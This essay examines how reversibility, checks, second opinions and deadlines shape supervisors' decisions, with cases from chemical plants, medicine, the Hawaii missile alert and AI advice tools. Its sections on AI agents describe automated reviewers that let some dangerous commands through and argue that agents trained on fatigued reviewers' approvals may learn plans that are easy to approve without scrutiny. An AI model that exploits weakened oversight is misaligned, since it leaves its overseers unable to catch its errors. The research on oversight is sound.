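A supervisor who can undo a decision has less to fear from a mistake and less reason to wait. How reversible a decision is depends on how much undoing it would cost, how long that would take, and how completely it would restore the earlier situation. If the chemical plant operator cuts the feed to the reactor by a third, a colleague can restore it within minutes with little lost output. Draining the reactor ruins the batch and may stop production for a day, and venting the contents into the air cannot be undone.

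Reversing an action is different from withdrawing a declaration. Suppose the operator orders an evacuation and then learns that the sensor was faulty. The reactor needs no repair, but 200 people are standing in the car park and the fire brigade is on its way. The operator has to reach everyone who heard the order, including those who heard it second-hand, and convince them that the newer message is correct. Withdrawing the order also cannot undo injuries from the evacuation, such as a fall on the stairs.

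### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when later information might show that preserving it is better. Building now gives up the chance to use that information, while leaving the land alone keeps both options. A developer should therefore build only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by at least the value of that chance. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible commitments too readily.

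The same reasoning applies to a supervisor. Suppose a fault has a probability of 0.7. Intervening gains 100 if the fault is real and loses 150 if it is not, and doing nothing counts as zero. Acting now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25

A decisive reading will arrive shortly, and the delay costs 10. An operator who waits for it will intervene only if the fault is real, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

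On these figures, an operator who had to choose immediately should act, because 0.7 is above the 0.6 threshold for acting. But this operator can wait, and acting now would lose 35 compared with waiting. The flight director on Apollo 13 was waiting for the same kind of information when he asked for one more check before permanently closing a fuel cell's valve.

Now suppose the operator can undo a mistaken intervention, so that it costs 20 in total instead of 150. Acting now is then worth

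0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64

Acting first is then better than waiting, although the operator is as likely to be wrong as before. In general, acting first is better when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong act after any undoing, is less than the loss from waiting for the reading. Here, that is true as long as the loss from undoing a mistake is less than about 33.

The figure of 64 assumes that the operator always discovers a mistake in time. Any mistake they miss still means a loss of 150, so acting first is better than waiting only if they catch about nine mistakes in ten. An operator who treats the question as settled after acting may catch none, in which case the value falls back to 25. The undo option is therefore most useful to someone who keeps checking, as in provisional commitment, where a person acts but decides in advance when to review the decision.

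The harm from waiting can also be irreversible. The patient with the blocked breathing tube was losing oxygen, which can cause permanent brain damage within minutes. A doctor who replaces a clear tube by mistake, however, can usually carry on with the new one. Suppose that in the example the reading arrives too late to help in half of the cases with a real fault. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25, which is no better than acting at once when the action can't be undone. If the reading is too late more often than that, the operator should act at once.

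### Satisfaction with choices that stay open

People may also think differently about a decision once they know they can change it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught photography to 64 Harvard students, who each printed two of their own pictures and gave one up. The experimenters told some students they could swap the prints during the next few days and told the others the choice was final. Some students then reported how they felt about their prints over the following days, while the rest only predicted how they would feel.

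Students' preference for the print they had kept grew more when the choice was final than when they could still swap (p = 0.03). Only one student asked to swap. The students who made predictions did not expect any difference. After exclusions, the comparison of actual feelings involved about 25 people.

Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which they told students whether they could exchange their choice only after they had made it. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose either their third or fourth favourite to take home. About half of them ranked the posters again 15 minutes later. Those who could not exchange their poster now ranked it 0.71 places higher on average, while those who had a month to exchange it showed no significant change. When the researchers described the experiment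 to other people, most said they would prefer the version that allowed exchanges.

Bullens and colleagues then studied whether people keep thinking about the options while a choice is still open, and concluded that they do. In the first experiment in *Keeping one's options open* (2011), as long as people could still change their decision, ideas related to it came to mind more readily than neutral ones. In the second, a reversible choice reduced people's working memory capacity and increased their regret, and the reduced capacity statistically accounted for the regret. Three more studies in *Reversible decisions* (2013) suggest that people who can still change their choice dwell on both the faults of what they chose and the attractions of what they rejected.

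Gilbert and Ebert's data give this explanation little support. Students who could still swap their prints rated how much they had thought about them at 5.45 out of 9, and the others at 5.25, but the difference was not significant. However, people may not notice how often a choice comes to mind.

*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and greater regret unequivocal. That is a strong word for an effect first shown in two experiments, one comparing about 25 students and the other 29. A large direct replication would support it better.

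Very little of this carries over to control rooms. Choosing a poster is a matter of taste, whereas a diagnosis can be wrong and people can be hurt as a result. Growing fonder of a decision because it is final could harm a supervisor's judgement, since it resembles fixation. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that someone who can still return a new car will examine its flaws more critically, and a supervisor should examine a reversible intervention in the same way. The finding about working memory is more worrying, because a supervisor who is still thinking about one decision may have less attention for a second fault, though the experiments did not test this.

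### Whether an undo option makes people careless

An undo option could also lead people to approve things carelessly. The closest evidence comes from shopping. The University of Florida's *UF Study* (1998) describes surveys in which the marketing researcher Stacy Wood asked 120 students how they would respond to shopping scenarios, and experiments in which people ordered real products from a catalogue. People were more likely to order, and decided faster, when the return policy was lenient. Wood (2001), in *Remote purchase environments*, also found that lenient policies shortened deliberation before a purchase but did not lengthen it afterwards.

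Deciding faster is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to undo, because the decision needs less checking. The lack of extra deliberation afterwards could be a bigger problem for supervisors. A shopper finds out that a jumper doesn't fit by trying it on, but the harm from a change that a supervisor approves may only appear weeks later or in another system. If supervisors check less before approving and no more afterwards, they may not discover a mistake while they can still undo it.

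Bullens and colleagues suggest a reason to expect the opposite. In *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), they propose that a reversible decision strengthens people's motivation to avoid losses more than their motivation to make gains, which might make them more careful. Researchers could test which effect is stronger among supervisors by giving them the same approval requests, some of them faulty, with and without an undo button. They would need to count both how many faulty requests people approved and how many of those mistakes they later corrected.

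### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly warned people across the state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. According to the preliminary findings of a US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation, presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a supervisor began an unannounced drill at 8.05 am, during a change of shift, by playing a recording to three warning officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included part of the script for a real attack, with the words "this is not a drill". The incoming shift's supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not there to oversee it.

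The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". They selected a live alert from a drop-down menu that also contained test alerts. The software then displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was worded the same way for tests and real alerts. The screen did not show the message again for review. The officer clicked "yes", and no rule required a second person to agree.

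A clearer prompt could have stopped someone who meant to send a test and chose the wrong item. It would probably not have stopped an officer who believed that a missile was coming, because "yes" was then the correct answer. (Wiley said that the FCC could not fully assess the officer's account because the officer had refused an interview.) A better check would have been to ask the other officers, who knew that it was a drill. Asking would have been worth the short delay even with a missile minutes away. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

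The agency then took 38 minutes to correct the alert over the systems that had carried it. The table follows Wiley's timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8.08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is live |
| 8.09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8.10 | The director tells US Pacific Command that there is no missile, which it already knows |
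| 8.12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert |
| 8.13–8.26 | Staff contact counties and broadcasters while calls from the public congest the phone lines |
| 8.20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8.27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8.30 | Staff call FEMA, the federal emergency agency, about which type of message to use |
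| 8.31 | An official logs in and starts writing the correction |
| 8.45 | The agency sends it |

The agency knew by 8.10 at the latest that there was no missile, so most of the delay was a late declaration rather than a result of uncertainty. The cancellation at 8.12 only stopped equipment from sending the alert again. It did not remove the warning from phones that had already received it or send an all-clear. The agency could cancel the alert quickly but had no prepared way to retract the warning.

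The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) says in its timeline that it issued the correction after FEMA authorized it. But according to Wiley, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds once the agency got through on its second attempt. DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* reports that the officer who sent the alert did not respond to an instruction to cancel it, and a colleague had to take over. This cannot explain much of the delay either, because the cancellation went out five minutes after the alert.

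Staff took far longer to meet about a correction and prepare it. They met 17 minutes after the director spoke to Pacific Command, and preparing the correction took another 14 minutes after the official logged in. The agency had a template for the alert but none for a correction, and McGinnis notes that the drill checklist did not explain how to correct a false alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it.

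Afterwards, the agency required two officers to validate every alert and created a correction template. A second officer makes a false alert less likely but may delay a real one. The template does not delay real alerts, and it reduces the harm from false ones, so it slightly lowers how much evidence officers need before warning the public. But it cannot remove all the harm. McGinnis warned that false alerts can weaken public trust in later warnings, and even a quick correction may not fully restore it.

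### Sorting an AI agent's actions

AI developers now use reversibility to help decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. In a report that followed an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend matching human oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, because people cannot approve every step. They cite Singapore government guidance that calls for approval of irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits set by the user. They also describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, which asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences.

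Developers can also make more actions reversible. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. They argue that whoever controls the environment an agent runs in should be responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, since stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done.

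Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it lets other actions go ahead without asking the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. In the company's study, it blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the paid testers and allowed the other 116.

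Commands are hard to sort in advance because whether a command can be undone may depend on the situation. For example, the programming command "git reset --hard" returns files to their last saved version. This does no harm if nothing has changed since then, but it can destroy a day's work if something has. Anthropic therefore gives its reviewer information about unsaved changes before such a command runs.

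The destination also matters. Uploading code to a team's private store may be routine, but uploading it to a public one may reveal secrets. The team can delete the public copy but not the copies that strangers have already made, just as the sender of a false alert no longer controls its consequences.

Two actions can also be harmless separately but irreversible together. An agent loses no data if it only deletes the backup or only overwrites the original, but doing both destroys the data. A reviewer who judges each action without knowing about the other could approve both.

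If a developer wrongly labels an action as irreversible, the user gets an unnecessary approval request, which adds to approval fatigue. The opposite mistake may let the agent do permanent damage before anyone checks the action. In the worked example, acting first was better only if the undo succeeded at least about nine times in ten. On those figures, a developer who is 80% sure that a user could undo an action should still make the agent wait for the check.

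## Checks and second opinions that reopen a decision

A check that can correct a wrong decision may also overturn a right one. Suppose the chemical plant operator's first explanation of a strange reading is right with probability a. The plant then introduces a measure such as a checklist, which leads the operator to correct a share c of the wrong first answers and to abandon a share u of the right ones. The operator's accuracy changes by

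(1 − a) × c − a × u

If an operator is right four times in five, a check or second opinion will make them less accurate unless they correct wrong answers more than four times as readily as they abandon right ones. The same check could therefore help beginners and harm experts, who have fewer wrong answers to correct. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. It also leaves out the time an operator spends doubting a right answer before confirming it, and in an emergency that delay may do more harm than an occasional change of mind.

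### Teaching people about biases

Bias training aims to teach people to recognise errors such as anchoring and premature closure in their own thinking. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that measures aimed only at biases have had inconsistent benefits. One reason is that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do.

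The training also requires people to spot a bias while it is affecting them. Even specialists who read finished cases at leisure could not agree on which biases were present. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* notes that researchers also struggle to observe or record doctors' thinking, which makes it hard to tell whether training has changed it.

Training seems to work better when it is about a particular subject. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a primary care programme that combined continuing education between physicians and neurosurgeons with a standard questionnaire. Diagnostic errors fell by 77%, but this result comes from a single study that can't separate the effect of the teaching from that of the questionnaire. The programme does appear to have taught medicine rather than psychology. Similarly, Skitka's students followed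 fewer wrong instructions after learning how people go wrong with automated aids. Sánchez, however, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

### Diagnostic checklists

A diagnostic checklist reminds doctors of diseases they might not think of. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, a report of a randomised experiment, explains why the reminder should come early. The diagnoses doctors have in mind determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. General practitioners who think of several diagnoses at the start ask their patients more questions. If the right diagnosis occurs to doctors only late, they are less likely to settle on it, even when new evidence supports it.

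*Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* covers four studies of checklists, with mixed results. Two Canadian cardiology studies found that accuracy improved with a checklist, one when experts used it to verify a diagnosis and the other when doctors used it to review a heart examination. In a third study, a checklist of symptoms made no difference. The fourth, in emergency care, concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting further diagnoses.

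A list of possible causes includes only those its writers thought of. If the plant's list for a high temperature reading omits a blocked cooling line, an operator who works through it may become more confident that the sensor is at fault. A long list also takes time and can lead the operator to jump between diagnoses, as Rudolph saw the anaesthesia trainees do.

### Deliberate reflection

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed a more demanding exercise. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then lists the findings that support it and those that contradict it. The doctor then names alternatives, does the same for each, and ranks all the diagnoses before giving a final one. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) report in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* that this was the most consistently successful approach of its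 kind in their earlier review, with benefits in five studies. Some of that research found a benefit only in complex cases.

Lambe and colleagues then tested the exercise on 186 medical students in Dublin, who each had an hour for four written cases. A control group gave only a first impression. The others did the exercise and had to name either two or six alternatives.

| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list |
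|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy. The students who reflected changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one 30 times and a right diagnosis to a wrong one 40 times. They corrected roughly 13% of their wrong first answers and abandoned roughly 20% of their right ones. The difference could easily be chance, but the results show no sign of a benefit that would justify spending up to 15 minutes per case.

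The last column shows that in nearly three cases in ten, students had written down the right diagnosis and then chosen another. This suggests that they needed to know which findings separate one disease from another, rather than to consider more alternatives. Reflection cannot supply that knowledge. Asking for six alternatives instead of two produced no improvement, though students asked for six managed only three on average.

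Lambe and colleagues suggest that students may already reason slowly and analytically, so they have less to gain than experienced doctors. The cases in their study also had no secondary diagnoses, so they may have been too simple for the method to help. Reflection also gives an operator no new evidence, so two minutes would usually be better spent reading the gauge on the vessel than reconsidering the temperature display.

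### Why fixation has no simple fix

Reflection also relies on the person who made the mistake to find it. Machteld Van der Vlugt and Peter Wieringa point out that training and alarms aim to prevent fixation and do little for someone already fixated (in Johnson, ed., 2002, *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*). They cite De Keyser and Woods's observation that fixated operators rejected advice and ignored weak alarm signals.

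Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010), in *No simple fix for fixation errors*, used an insight problem to look for ways out of fixation, then considered what anaesthetists might learn from the results. An insight problem is a puzzle that tempts people into an approach that cannot work, and psychologists use such puzzles both to induce fixation and to study how people escape it. The solver needs no medical knowledge, so ignorance of medicine cannot explain a failure. But unlike a patient, a puzzle does not deteriorate while the solver thinks, or show a brief improvement that seems to confirm the wrong idea, so a strategy that works on a puzzle may fail in an operating theatre.

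The three patterns De Keyser and Woods described also seem to need different remedies. A doctor who keeps repeating one treatment needs another hypothesis. A doctor who has tried everything but the right answer has plenty of hypotheses and may need to recheck one they ruled out. A doctor who believes all is well must first be persuaded that there is a problem.

In *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) worked with anaesthesia staff at Harvard Medical School to develop a technique for reducing fixation and a course to teach it. Rudolph thought that doctors became fixated partly because their ways of talking and testing kept out information that could correct them. The remedy was to get them to question their own view of the situation. After testing the technique, Rudolph revised the theory and some of the measures, and described modes of problem-solving, including vagabonding.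 The thesis is therefore better evidence about how doctors fail than about whether the course prevents those failures.

Rudolph attributed the failures to limits in reflection, communication and self-monitoring rather than to weak technical knowledge. This seems to conflict with Mamede's experiments, in which knowledge of the diseases protected the doctors. Both could be right if the anaesthesia trainees knew the standard steps for a blocked tube but did not carry them out, while the doctors in Mamede's experiments did not know which findings mattered.

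### A fresh observer

An observer who has not heard the current diagnosis can reach their own conclusion from the evidence. Suppose a plant operator has to choose between a faulty sensor and a blocked cooling line and is right 80% of the time. If a colleague looks at the same readings separately, is also right 80% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the operator, the colleague will disagree with 80% of the operator's wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

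Suppose an operator and a colleague independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. Only the operator is right in 16% of cases, and only the colleague in another 16%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the operator should read the gauge rather than switch to the colleague's answer.

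These figures depend on the colleague judging the situation independently. If the operator says "it's only the sensor" while handing over the readings, the colleague may agree without thinking, and their agreement adds nothing. It also adds little if both of them rely on the same display. A colleague who is new to the problem also needs time to catch up and may propose causes that the operator has already ruled out. The operator can limit this by sharing the readings and any test results, but not the conclusion.

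Van der Vlugt and Wieringa argue that to change a fixated person's behaviour, an observer first has to understand why it makes sense to that person. The observer cannot do this without hearing the person's diagnosis. To keep their own opinion independent, the observer can commit to it before asking the operator to explain the diagnosis.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's

Designers have tried to build the same independence into machine advice. Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared these features with ordinary recommendations with explanations. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), people who received the advice only on demand or after a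 delay relied on it less when it was wrong, but did not perform better overall. They presumably lost about as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad. People also tended to find the most effective features frustrating or cumbersome.

In the preprint *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose cases with a customised AI system that gave its opinion either before or after the clinician's own. The system then combined the two opinions and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher when it went second (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two orders, which favoured the AI going first, was not significant (p = 0.22).

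This does not refute the case for having clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, which matters most when the AI is wrong. If the AI is usually right, clinicians who adopt its view will score well on average even if they also adopt its mistakes. The overall scores do not show how many of those mistakes clinicians accepted under each order. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that clinicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so there is little sign that their independent judgement added much on these cases.

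Other measures of this kind have done worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who do not enjoy effortful thinking and may most need a reason to stop and check. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, adds that some studies have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse.

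Extra time does not reliably improve judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. They seem to have become more sceptical in general without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The participants chose how long to take, so an imposed delay might have a different effect. But a delay that provides no new evidence gives people little basis for distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice.

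People can still abandon an answer they recorded before seeing advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, AI advice improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases participants accepted wrong advice and made an error they would probably not have made without it. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

AI support can help with both errors in a narrower task. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to standard reading by two people. The AI-supported readings identified 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard readings, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Open-ended diagnosis is harder to improve with AI support. In another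 trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

### Questions about the machine's plan

AI agents often present a plan before they start work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions about the plan help people review it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, a second had to say how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

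People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected work unnecessarily, which the researchers measured on the two tasks without errors. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although they were less effective.

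Even the advantage of examining assumptions is uncertain. The group that did this was the most accurate in the raw results, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The paper describes the adjusted ranking of the groups as consistent with the raw one, but it is nearly the reverse, so one of the analyses may contain a mistake.

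*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a better result for questions that the AI itself asks. People became more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones, though they still tended to follow the wrong ones.

### Evidence for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids stop recommending answers and instead highlight the most likely hypotheses, then give evidence for and against any that the user wants to examine. He calls this approach evaluative AI. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies it to skin cancer, with a tool that shows which features of an image support or count against each possible diagnosis. A plant operator with such an aid would see the case for a blocked cooling line even if they believed the sensor was faulty.

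Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that this approach made people more accurate and less reliant on the machine than a recommendation did, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. Participants sorted house prices into low, medium or high.

Kornowicz got a less favourable result in an experiment where 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

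| Aid | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | Facts people mentioned using |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 | 3.1 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 1.6 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly. Given their spread, evaluative AI is unlikely to have improved on no aid by more than about 0.01, and it could have been considerably worse than no aid. It slowed people down by about ten seconds per estimate. Only 63% of those who could request the evidence looked at both sides every time.

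The last column is a bigger problem for Miller's idea. People who had any kind of aid later reported using fewer of the facts than people who had none, and the evaluative group reported the fewest. A list of arguments may replace a person's own search for evidence, much as a recommendation does. But Miller intended the approach for rare, important decisions by experts, who might use the evidence better. Kornowicz tested lay people on a guessing task with a bonus of at most £6.

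Arguments against the machine's answer may help more if people see them only when their trust in the machine is high. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered multiple-choice questions, and doctors made diagnoses, before seeing an AI's answer. After each question or diagnosis, they rated their trust in the AI out of ten. When trust was high, some participants also saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. At these moments, participants who saw the reasons accepted wrong answers 10% to 23% less often and made 8% to 20% more correct final decisions than those who did not. The total of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers fell by 19% to 36%, so the drop in wrong acceptances was not cancelled out by more wrong rejections.

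Always showing the counter-arguments was less helpful. With an overconfident AI, people performed worse in high-trust moments than they did with no counter-arguments. Perhaps they stopped reading them, as people may have stopped noticing the constant "Verify" reminder in Skitka's simulation. The benefit of showing them selectively is somewhat uncertain, because the arguments could also have changed who went on to report high trust, making the groups less comparable. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and a control room would need a way to measure trust without asking after every decision.

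### Whether overseeing AI agents erodes the ability to do it

All these measures depend on someone being able to recognise a mistake when a check reveals it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually destroys this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's point about unused skills to reviewing agents' work, arguing that people who are out of practice approve more work that merely sounds confident. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

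Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence of weak oversight, but it does not show that the developers' oversight had worsened. The evidence for a decline comes from individual users' accounts and research on related activities, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose the training loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it.

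One study that Sánchez reviews comes closer to measuring a loss of skill. After doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, and the AI flagged growths on a screen rather than acting by itself as an agent does. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents and compare their unassisted skill with that of similar people who do not.

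Mitchell and colleagues also collect possible remedies in six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent groups related changes so that the reviewer can judge them together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them |
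| Training and exercises | The reviewer regularly does the underlying task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | The reviewer takes compulsory breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the work |

Mitchell and colleagues' inventory lists candidate measures, which they have not tested together. Two of the monitoring measures are their own new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake, and the other tracks whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires. They concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

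Some of the measures do not rely on a tired reviewer's judgement. A scheduled break happens whether or not the reviewer feels inattentive, and a planted error reveals inattention that the reviewer may not notice. But planted errors measure only how often a reviewer accepts faulty work. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all, so an organisation would also have to plant sound work that looks unusual and count how often the reviewer rejects it.

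## Deadlines, triggers and scheduled reviews that prevent endless delay

When an emergency commander with decision inertia already has all the information that will arrive in time, another check or second opinion does little to help. The commander needs a reason to stop deliberating. Organisations can provide one by deciding beforehand, when nobody is under pressure, how much evidence or time is enough. But a deadline can also push people to act on poor evidence, so its value depends largely on how easily they can revise the decision afterwards.

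### Fifteen minutes to declare a nuclear emergency

The operators at Three Mile Island declared an emergency almost three hours after the accident began. US nuclear plants now keep lists of emergency action levels. The Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Action Level* describes these as the specific events or symptoms that would signal an emergency to the staff. Each level belongs to one of four classes, from an "unusual event", which poses no threat to the public, up to a "general emergency". According to guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, classifying emergencies also helps outside authorities decide in time how to protect the public.

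The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a time limit when it revised its emergency rules in the Federal Register (2011). A plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications available that it has passed an action level. The clock starts when the indications are available, even if the crew overlooks them. A crew that has identified the right class after four minutes must declare promptly and not use up the other 11. Operators also must not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to fix the fault and avoid declaring.

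Some triggers also limit how long staff can spend checking. Under one plant's chart, published by the NRC, staff have 30 minutes after a fire alarm in certain areas to find out whether there is a fire. If they can't, the plant declares an unusual event. A faulty detector in a room that nobody can reach in time will therefore lead to a declaration without a fire. The harm is small, because this is the lowest emergency class and the plant can end the emergency once someone has looked. The chart also lets the emergency coordinator declare on judgement alone, which covers dangers that its writers did not foresee.

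The NRC tracks how often crews classify emergencies and notify the authorities accurately and on time. A plant needs a score of at least 90% over two years to stay in the best performance band. However, crews make most of these declarations in drills, where they expect an emergency. The NRC has recognised this problem and, according to the Federal Register, told its staff to help develop challenging exercise scenarios that would not prime participants' responses. Even a perfect score would not show that the rule protects the public, since serious accidents are too rare for a comparison.

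The requirement may change. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that the NRC was on course to finish overhauling its rules by 23 November 2026. In July the NRC proposed letting all reactor types use performance-based emergency planning, which relies less on detailed requirements and more on what a plant can demonstrate.

### Saying aloud that a plan has failed

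In 2005 Elaine Bromiley went into an English clinic for routine sinus surgery. Once she was under anaesthetic, the doctors could not get a tube into her windpipe or push enough air into her lungs. They kept trying to insert the tube while her oxygen level stayed dangerously low for about 20 minutes. A nurse had fetched the equipment for opening the airway through the neck and told the doctors it was ready, but they did not use it. Bromiley never regained consciousness.

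The guideline of the UK's Difficult Airway Society, which the society revised in 2025, is meant to break this kind of loop. It sets out four plans:

- **Plan A:** insert a tube into the windpipe.
- **Plan B:** insert a device that sits above the windpipe.
- **Plan C:** ventilate the patient through a face mask.
- **Plan D:** cut through the front of the neck.

When a plan fails, the anaesthetist declares the failure aloud and moves to the next one. The 2015 edition allowed three attempts to insert the tube, plus one by a more experienced colleague, before the anaesthetist had to declare a failed intubation.

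Unlike a private judgement, the declaration ends the series of attempts, each of which may seem worth making because the last one nearly worked. It also lets everyone in the room know what comes next, so a nurse who has the equipment ready does not have to contradict a senior doctor to get it used. The Avianca crew did not use a phrase for their fuel shortage that the controllers would have recognised.

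How easily the team can revise its decision depends on the plan. Giving up on the tube loses very little, because if the device in Plan B works, the team has time to think and can wake the patient, operate with the device in place, or try again in another way. The anaesthetist should therefore declare the early failures quickly. A cut in the neck is much harder to undo, but by then the patient may be minutes from brain damage, so the anaesthetist should not wait for certainty about the last failure either.

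Late declarations still happen. In *Management of Difficult Tracheal Intubation*, Joffe and colleagues (2019) reviewed US malpractice claims and found that the surgical airway came late in 39% of those where the team could neither intubate nor oxygenate the patient. Patients rarely sue over an emergency that ended well, so this figure doesn't show how often teams delay in general. It also doesn't show whether spoken declarations would have helped. Testing that would require comparing teams that use them with similar teams that don't, probably in simulators, because these emergencies are so rare.

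### Starting antibiotics before the diagnosis is certain

English hospitals commit provisionally to treating suspected serious infections and schedule a review, under guidance called "Start smart, then focus". The doctor takes samples, starts antibiotics promptly and writes down the reason. After 48 to 72 hours, a doctor reviews the prescription and decides whether to stop it, change the drug, switch from a drip to tablets or continue.

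The review is scheduled for when new evidence should arrive, since laboratory cultures usually take a day or two. After six hours, the doctor would know little more than before. The chemical plant operator could likewise cut the feed to the reactor at once and plan to restore it if the gauge on the vessel reads normal after five minutes.

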